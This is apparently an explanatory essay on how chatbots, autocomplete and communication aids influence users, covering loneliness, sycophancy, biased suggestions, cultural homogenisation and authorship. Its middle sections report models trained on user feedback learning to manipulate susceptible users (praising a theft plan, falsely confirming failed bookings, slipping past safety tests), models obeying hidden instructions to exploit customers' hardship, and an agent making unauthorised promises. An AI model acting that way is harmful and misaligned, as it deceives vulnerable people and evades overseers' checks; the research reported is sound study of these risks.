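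The same person can also experience both relief and harm. Ines might feel less lonely after half an hour with Jude but be lonelier by the spring if those evenings replace the drama club. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and makes no demands. This makes it easier company for a socially anxious person, but it also gives them less practice with other people. The experiments that found relief from loneliness cannot show which effect is larger over time, because they lasted a week at most and the researchers set the length of each conversation.

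## How training can teach a model to target susceptible users

If training rewards a model for pleasing users, and harmful replies please some of them, the model can learn to give harmful replies to those users and behave well with everyone else. This can happen without anyone at the chatbot company wanting lonely or distressed people to receive such replies. The idea comes from an experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024).

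### How user feedback enters training

Preference training has mostly relied on paid annotators, who judge replies according to written guidelines. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so training can favour only what pleases annotators in general. Companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, heart reactions and whether they come back the next day. This feedback is free and comes from the people the product is for. But users reveal a great deal about themselves, which allows training to favour different replies for different people. Their approval is also a poor guide to what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with a risk of disempowerment.

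OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals the company combines to score replies, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves, and giving more weight to user approval reduces the influence of the other signals.

Even a modest bias in the scores can change behaviour a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of preference training, in which the probability of each reply changes like this:

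new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states something false, and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, the trained model will agree 40% of the time with β at 1 and 65% with β at 2. If corrections scored higher, the same training would make the model agree less often.

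Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

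In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred reply in three collections of human judgments was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so these results do not show that most people want flattery. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website and slightly negative in one designed to capture diverse values. How much feedback favors agreement therefore depends heavily on who gives it. An average can also hide a few people who reward harmful replies, and the 2024 experiment tested how their feedback affects a model during training.

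### The experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

1. The model talked with simulated users, whose opening situations another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
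4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. KTO can learn from single replies marked good or bad, whereas standard preference training needs comparisons between two replies.
5. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle began again until the ratings stopped rising.

They did this separately in four settings.

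| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and hopes for approval | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, hotel room or table, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | State that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
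| Political questions | Reveals a political view through the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid getting caught.

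### When only 2% of users are susceptible

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. This is plausible for a failed booking, because the customer cannot see that it failed, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded sound advice.

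Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising the others properly. Training would favour this if, to use invented numbers, ordinary users gave proper answers an average rating of 0.8 and manipulative ones 0.1, while gameable users gave proper answers 0.6 and manipulative ones 0.9.

| What the model does | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
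|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers properly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.796 |
| Always manipulates | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Manipulates only gameable users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Manipulating every user would lower the average rating so much that the company would notice at once. Manipulating only the 2% of users who are gameable produces the highest average rating, but the gain is just 0.006, which would look like a slight improvement in customer satisfaction. The training signal is much stronger than this small gain, because manipulation raises gameable users' ratings by 0.3 and the profile in the model's input lets it learn to answer them differently.

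The model also has to identify which users are gameable. With these numbers, manipulating an ordinary user by mistake reduces the reward by 0.7, so manipulation raises the expected reward only if the chance that someone is gameable is above 70%. A stranger's first message would rarely justify that much confidence, but months of stored notes about Ines might. In one version of the experiment, the two groups began with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

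### Why the obvious remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. This made little difference in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples were as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The four versions of this filter they tried often reduced harm, but none worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, so those conversations stayed in the training data.

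Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained models and the original, and they showed none at all for the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations continued. A quiz question with a wrong answer suggested is too unlike a gullible person describing a relapse to trigger the behaviour.

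The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers had a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer, so it cannot show whether the manipulation was in any sense deliberate.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The closest real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

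The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also observed that users' stored memories sometimes made the effects worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

OpenAI's checks before release resembled those that failed in the experiment. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive results. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous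 version, which took about a day.

This shows that a company can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic without meaning to, and that user approval can help the sycophantic version pass the final check. It is not evidence of targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in behaviour and did not report whether distressed or isolated users received worse replies than others. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

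### Do the results apply to real people and larger models?

The 2024 experiment used simulated users, which is a weakness because a model can learn quirks of the simulator that real people may not share. *LOGIGEN* (2026) documents this in AI agents that learned by completing tasks for a simulated user. When the simulator was very predictable, the agents kept earning high rewards while their real competence fell. A more varied simulator largely prevented the problem. Some of what Llama learned may likewise have worked only on another language model.

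Williams and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with people, partly because encouraging real users to relapse could be unethical. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. The model has less information about evaluators than about users, so evaluators should be harder to exploit.

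Meta has tested training on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would receive a heart. About one in a thousand did. They then used this reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly nine times the size of the one in the 2024 experiment. Real users tried three versions, each answering at least a million prompts. The version trained with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version trained with none, and the version with a heavy weight received 28% more. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

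The model's tone became more cheerful, but its safety scores fell, and its helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one. The heavily weighted version also began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several replies in a row. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so training rewarded farewells. No one at Meta wanted this, and it may even have reduced how much people talked to the model. Han and colleagues did not look for targeting of susceptible people, but their results show that training on real reactions can exploit a weakness in the feedback, and that this is not limited to very small models.

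Williams and colleagues also found the harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All these models are well behind today's best, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading one. More capable models might be less affected by such training, but they might also recognise a susceptible person from fewer clues.

Describing users as gullible in their profiles could have made the targets too obvious, so the researchers replaced that description with a favourite colour, so that gameable users liked red things and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. In most versions without any profile, it also learned to distinguish the two groups from their messages alone. But half the users in these extra tests were gameable, so the tests do not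 prove that a model could pick out 2% of users by a sign as arbitrary as favourite colour.

The experiment's designers acknowledge that other features of it were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful activity tended to enjoy it. The results show that targeting can emerge from ordinary training methods, but they don't measure how often it happens in commercial products.

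### Memory, warmth and hidden instructions

Several newer studies found that chatbots can treat susceptible people worse even without training on their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, with messages that invited them to agree when they shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't explain the increase.

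Memory can have a similar effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving the model the earlier chat, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems, apparently because of the step that extracts notes from the conversation. But in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout.

Training a model to be friendly can also make it less accurate, especially with unhappy users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on warmer versions of ordinary replies. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 6.8 percentage points higher when the question contained nothing personal and 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness. Their scores on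 standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. When the researchers trained two of the models to be cold instead, accuracy mostly held up or improved, which suggests that warmth caused the errors.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When the researchers trained a small model on rules promoting each of 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the rules promoted the opposite of each value. They had chosen values likely to cause problems, and 20 random values had mixed effects, so the result shows that such rules can increase inappropriate agreement,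 not that they typically do.

Finally, a business can make a model target susceptible users by adding a single sentence to the system prompt. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise customers choosing between two options, then secretly instructed each model to promote the option it had not recommended. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money worries to do so. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but once instructed, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

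The business may have intended only to sell more vouchers, but its instruction was enough to make a model use a customer's hardship as a sales argument. Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting of this kind. Despite instructions to sell seat selection, one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, advised a customer with little money not to pay for it.

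## Suggested words and the opinions they carry

Unlike a chatbot, a writing assistant supplies words that the user will send to somebody else. It can therefore change what the user says, and several experiments show that it can also change what they think.

Suppose a girl from the drama club texts Ines to ask whether she is coming on Thursday. Ines hasn't decided, but she starts typing "Thanks for asking, I", and her phone suggests "can't make it this week". The suggestion gives her no reason to stay at home, but it is polite and takes one tap, while any other reply means turning down an answer already on the screen.

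### Experiments with biased autocomplete

Earlier studies had suggested that a biased writing assistant could affect people's reviews of films or restaurants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such an assistant could also change opinions on a public issue. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two groups had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one of these groups and criticise it for the other.

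Sentences written with an assistant were about twice as likely to support the position in its suggestions as sentences written without one. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but it also influenced those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues use the term *latent persuasion* for this effect, in which the model makes some views easier to express than others without anyone setting out to convince the writer.

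*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments on more contested topics, with 2,582 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an AI assistant that suggested phrases in favour of it, some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began, and others had no help. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided group. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, roughly comparable to the ten-point shifts that chatbots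 produce on a 100-point scale.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Seeing them while writing seems to add something, but the reason is less clear, because the assistant could suggest the same position again every time the writer paused, while people saw the list only before they started.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks beforehand, then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, while those of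 the control group did not.

Both teams measured attitudes soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use. The researchers also made the assistants strongly biased. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary email program has no instructions to favor one side, and any slant in its suggestions probably has a smaller effect.

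### Why warnings did not help

Few participants noticed the bias in the suggestions. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those who had help in the 2026 experiments called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people who agreed with the suggested opinion noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of people who disagreed with it.

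Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, as similar warnings have against misinformation. They warned some participants before the task and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings may work better in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's argument is clearly not the reader's own, so the reader can discount it, while a suggestion completes a sentence the writer has started. But the subjects and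 the warnings also differed, and nobody has compared the two situations directly.

### Judging a sentence before finishing a thought

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues asked 19 people to write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed each of them while replaying the session on screen. They call the process they found *reactive writing* and divide it into three steps:

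1. A suggestion appears during a pause and interrupts the thought that the writer was forming. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", one participant said.
2. The writer checks whether they agree with the suggestion. Many keep it if it simply doesn't contradict them.
3. The writer rewords it or adds an example from their own life, but often leaves the main idea in place.

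One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several of the assistant's criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still influenced what the essay was about. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Similarly, Ines might accept "can't make it this week" and add her own excuse, that she has a chemistry test, even though the idea of refusing came from her phone.

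Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, presumably because judging suggestions takes time. If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were about four times as high. When the researchers counted only the words people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

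These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model based its suggestions partly on what the person had already typed. Someone who began writing about addiction would see more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the unaided group, while people with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and family.

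### Believing what one has written

Reactive writing explains how a suggested idea gets into an essay, but not why the writer still holds it in a survey afterwards. A rival explanation from psychology is that people come to believe what they have written. According to self-perception theory, this happens because people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, so someone who has just defended standardised testing concludes that they must support it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people are uncomfortable when their words conflict with their opinion, so they change the opinion. Or writing for one side may just make that side's arguments easier to remember.

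Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, who made up about 30% of those with an assistant in the first experiment. This suggests that seeing the suggestions was enough to change people's opinions. Yet people who read the list of arguments, which made the same case as the assistant, shifted less.

Bhat and colleagues' findings could reconcile these results. A person who accepts no suggested text may still write about a suggested topic in their own words and then be persuaded by their own essay. The two explanations may therefore be successive stages of one process. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

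Delaying the suggestions could help distinguish between the explanations. The interface in *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of AI help and reasoning, hides the assistant until the writer has submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. If suggestions work mainly by interrupting unfinished thoughts, this delay should make them much less influential. If people mainly come to believe what they write, the delay should reduce that influence only when it changes what they write.

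### Writing that sounds more alike

Writing assistants' suggestions can also reflect cultural assumptions. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instructions to favour either culture. It always suggested pizza or sushi first as Indian participants' favourite food, and Christmas first as their favourite festival.

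Suggestions barely changed the share of Indian participants who chose Christmas, but they did change how people described Indian festivals. One person writing unaided about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The emails also became more alike, though they contained few obvious cultural references. A simple statistical model correctly classified the author as Indian or American for 83% of the unaided emails but only 60% of the assisted ones.

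Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that corrected grammar explained why Indian writing moved towards American writing, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. The evidence of this shift is fairly good for this task, but only 24 Indian participants wrote unaided, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 finished essays by Chinese university students and counted certain kinds of word before and after. The table shows the averages per 1,000 words.

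| Version | Words such as "we" and "you" | Cautious words such as "perhaps" | Emphatic words such as "undoubtedly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 17.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

All four models removed most of the words students had used to address their readers, but only Gemini cut cautious wording by half. The researchers had asked for text that met the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", so the models were partly following instructions. The study shows what a writer can lose by making such a request, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a student asks only for corrections.

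In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with comments from an expert. The models changed the meaning even when asked to fix only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

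Other evidence suggests that AI rewriting usually preserves meaning. Nature Asia describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and had three older models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. This may be compatible with the evidence that rewriting changes meaning, because a text can score as very similar overall even if one important sentence now means the opposite.

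AI help can make each person's writing more varied even as it makes different people's writing more alike. *A Multi-Dialectal, Longitudinal Corpus of Human-AI Hybrid Language Production* (2026) found that AI help increased the variety of words people used. Agarwal and colleagues found the same for Indian participants, whose vocabulary became about as varied as the Americans'.

People writing in a second language have good reasons to use these tools, since readers may judge them by their mistakes. Indian participants finished their tasks about 35% faster with suggestions. But about 53% of their text came from the assistant, compared with 42% for Americans, and they gained less speed from each suggestion than Americans did. Those who depend most on the help may therefore give up more of their own style. The larger risk for a minority culture is cumulative, because if millions of people accept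 the same bland description of a festival, later models may learn from those texts and suggest it more often.

### The shy person who prefers the machine's wording

For weeks, a shy man has put off asking his flatmate to stop playing music after eleven. He asks an assistant to write the message and likes the draft much better than anything he could have written. Supplying the words for him is not in itself overreach. People have long sent greetings cards with someone else's verse inside. He asked for help, he can see the result, and without it he might have said nothing.

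But his satisfaction with the draft is weak evidence that it expresses his view. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model as they wished. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote unaided. The share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, while participants who used the model only for information or advice showed no such increase. People chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

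Neutral wording does little harm in an essay about happiness, but it may make a complaint fail completely. If the draft ends "no worries if not", the flatmate may keep playing music, and the shy man may not notice the problem because the message sounds so friendly. *PersonaMail* (2026), which presents an email assistant that adapts to personal preferences, describes how generic drafts can lose a writer's humour and casual tone. A tool that learned the shy man's style would not necessarily fix his message, because his difficulty is with the request itself.

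The help is much safer if the shy man knows what he wants before he sees a draft. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. The shy man would only need to write "no music after eleven". He could then check that the draft included it and let the assistant choose the other words. If he has no settled view and accepts whatever sounds reasonable, the assistant may be deciding how much he is entitled to ask for. This concern is greater for people who depend on suggestions to speak.

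### Agents that send messages themselves

A personal agent can send a message before the user has read it. Suppose the shy man lets an agent answer his routine messages. His sister asks whether their mother could stay with him for the winter. The agent treats this as a question about scheduling, finds that his calendar is free and replies that he would be delighted.

He authorised the agent to send messages, but not to make this promise. The participants in Bhat and colleagues' interviews felt in control because they could always change the text, but his sister has already read the promise. He can only take it back, which would be hard for someone who avoids awkward conversations. He may keep the promise instead, and even come to feel that he agreed to it. None of the autocomplete experiments tested this, because their participants wrote and submitted the text themselves.

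Requiring his approval before the agent sends anything would give him a chance to catch the mistake, but only if he reads the message. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees read every suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then began to trust the assistant and pressed the tab key without reading to the end.

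## Authorship when a machine speaks for a disabled person

People in the autocomplete experiments could have typed every word themselves at an ordinary speed. Gordon can spell out a sentence with his eyes, but so slowly that the conversation may have moved on before he finishes. Suggested sentences are therefore far more useful to him and harder for him to turn down. This raises the question of authorship, meaning how much of a message's content comes from the person in whose name it is sent.

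### Who uses communication aids, and why they are slow

Some people need a communication aid from early childhood because of a condition such as cerebral palsy. Others need one after a stroke, or because of motor neurone disease or certain cancers. Those who can spell can write whatever they like, but young children and some people with cognitive impairments choose from symbols or phrases that a designer, therapist or relative has stored. Other people therefore limited what they could say long before language models existed. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, point out that the basic word lists often follow the speech of children without disabilities.

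People who use communication aids typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while speech runs at 125 to 185, according to *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026). At 15 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes 40 seconds, long enough for someone else at the table to say a hundred words. Many users compensate by answering in one or two words, which can make them seem bored or less able than they are. The delay matters least when ordering coffee, because the user can prepare the order in advance, and most when telling a story or joining an argument.

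### What a language model adds

With word prediction, the user still writes most of the sentence. A language model can also expand a few keywords into a full sentence, or draft complete answers to the other speaker so the user only has to choose one.

Griffiths and colleagues used ChatGPT to simulate a communication aid that replies without input from its user. When the other speaker mentioned a pub crawl with a quiz, ChatGPT called it a perfect mix of fun and challenge and asked whether the pubs had been chosen yet. The reply could pass for good conversation, but it didn't express any person's opinion. The researchers then gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced small talk in her name. If a relative had written that profile, the small talk would express the relative's idea of her.

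When the model supplies more of a sentence, the user can speak faster, but less of the sentence is their own. In an earlier study that Weinberg and colleagues cite, some people gave up some authorship when pressed for time, while others worried that AI would change how they saw themselves. The study concerned humorous remarks, for which a minute's delay may be worse than sharing authorship with the model.

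### How much of the message comes from the user

Information theory provides a rough way to measure this trade. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among four equally likely replies answers two such questions, so it conveys 2 bits. It conveys less when some replies are more likely than others. For example, someone who takes the top suggestion 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time conveys about 1.4 bits per choice.

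Written English carries roughly 1 bit per character, an estimate that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. The figure is low because earlier letters make most later letters easy to guess.

Suppose Gordon's daughter asks how he is getting on with his new carer. He wants to reply, "She talks over me as if I were not here." His reply has 40 characters, counting spaces and the full stop.

| How Gordon replies | What he supplies | Information from him |
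|---|---|---|
| The device answers by itself | Nothing | 0 bits |
| He picks one of four suggested replies | One choice | At most 2 bits |
| He types keywords for the device to expand | "talks over me" | About 13 bits |
| He spells out the sentence | 40 characters | About 40 bits |

If he settles for "I'm still getting used to her", his daughter hears a complete, natural sentence, but his choice supplied at most 2 bits of information. Longer menus would barely help, because each extra bit requires twice as many replies. A menu that conveyed 40 bits would need about a trillion.

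This measure has serious gaps, because the number of bits shows how much the user contributed at that moment but not whether they meant it. A patient's "no" to an operation conveys one bit at most and may still be entirely their own decision. A user can select a stored phrase with one tap, but may have spent an hour composing it last year.

The measure also ignores meaning that two speakers work out together. Griffiths and colleagues describe a speech therapist who helps a child tell the story behind a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, who the story is about and who else is in the picture, and the child selects "nervous", "me" and "Mom". The story is the child's, even though each answer is a single word. Similarly, Gordon might choose "not great" and glance towards the kitchen, where the carer is. His daughter could ask, "Is it how she talks to you?" and he could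 nod. Her guess supplies most of the words, but he can see that she is guessing and can correct her.

### The precedent of facilitated communication

Griffiths and colleagues compare some uses of language models with facilitated communication, a discredited method in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm as the person points to letters. They use casuistry, which means judging a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already settled.

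Facilitated communication seemed to show that people with severe disabilities had unsuspected abilities. Children who had never written a word produced whole sentences. Some users also appeared to make allegations of sexual abuse, and American courts had to consider who wrote them, according to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*.

Researchers can use a blinded test, in which the user and the helper see different things, to find out which of them is choosing the words. If the user sees a cup and the helper sees a bus, and the pair type "bus", the word came from the helper.

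Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tested all 11 pupils who regularly used the method at two schools in a Finnish city. The pupils had used it for one to three years, and staff believed, because of the messages, that six of them had normal or even superior intelligence. Pupils and their helpers gave the right answer in 81 of 100 attempts when the helper knew it, but in 3 of 190 when the helper did not, even counting partly correct answers.

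The wrong answers also showed that the helpers were supplying words. In a reading task, the pupil and the helper saw different words 72 times. The helper's word appeared in 35 of the answers, and the pupil's word appeared at least in part in 2. In another task, pupils saw a rabbit asleep in a cage while the helpers had only the cue word "sleeps". One pair typed that a girl was sleeping in bed and that it was night.

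Defenders of the method object that tests make users anxious, and that some users struggle to find an exact word or to control their movements. Saloviita and colleagues allowed for this by having a speech therapist the pupils knew run the sessions in familiar rooms, and by counting approximate answers as correct. Eight of the ten pupils who took a pointing test picked out all ten pictures without help, so an inability to point does not explain most of the failures. One boy could write his name with a pen, but he produced "gåujy" with a helper whose eyes were closed.

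In *Facilitated communication and authorship*, Schlosser and colleagues (2014) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the messages come from the helpers. Psychologists attribute the messages to small movements that helpers make without realising it, and many helpers are astonished to learn that they wrote them. A later review by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found no new experiments on authorship and noted that at least 19 organisations had warned against the method.

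Some evidence suggests that disabled people who type with a helper do contribute to the text. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues, 2023) used software to compare how often common words and three-letter sequences appeared in years of writing by 17 Italian users. The software nearly always grouped texts by the same user together, even though everything typed with one helper should have a single style if helpers were the only authors. Among users who had worked with several helpers, the texts mainly resembled others typed with the same helper, but each user's style was still detectable. Nicoli and colleagues conclude that users and helpers write the texts jointly.

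That conclusion is compatible with the blinded tests, because style and content can have different sources. Nicoli and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show whose thoughts a text expresses. Helpers might also write differently for each user without knowing it. Nicoli and colleagues think this unlikely, since several helpers would have had to imitate the same user's habits while keeping their own. But helpers at one centre may share an impression of each user, and the study could not rule that out. The blinded tests are much stronger evidence for deciding whether a message is true or whether someone consented to something.

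### Where the comparison with AI holds

An aid that answers by itself closely resembles facilitated communication. The message is fluent and the listener credits it to the disabled person, but its content comes from a model or from whoever wrote the user's profile. A relative's good intentions would not make such messages authentic, just as a helper's sincerity did not in facilitated communication.

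The comparison is much weaker for Gordon. He can read each suggestion, refuse it and spell out something else with nobody touching him. Most users of facilitated communication had no other way to object that a message was not theirs, though four of the Finnish pupils sometimes resisted by pulling away, spitting or kicking. Griffiths and colleagues do not think every aid with a language model will repeat the old mistake. They think much depends on whether the user understands the message and consciously chooses it or helps to shape it.

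Software can also record which words the user typed and which the model added, whereas a helper's nudges leave no trace. Researchers could adapt the blinded test by showing a user a picture that neither the model nor the other speaker knows about, then asking the user to describe it with the suggestions switched on. Passing would show that the user can convey their own information despite the suggestions, but not that they meant every sentence they accepted in everyday use.

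### What users say

The most detailed account comes from Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used a communication aid for over a decade. He types on his phone and usually shows people the screen. For seven months he logged everything he typed in face-to-face conversation, almost 20,000 messages. He and his colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on the log, and he used it for three months in 2025.

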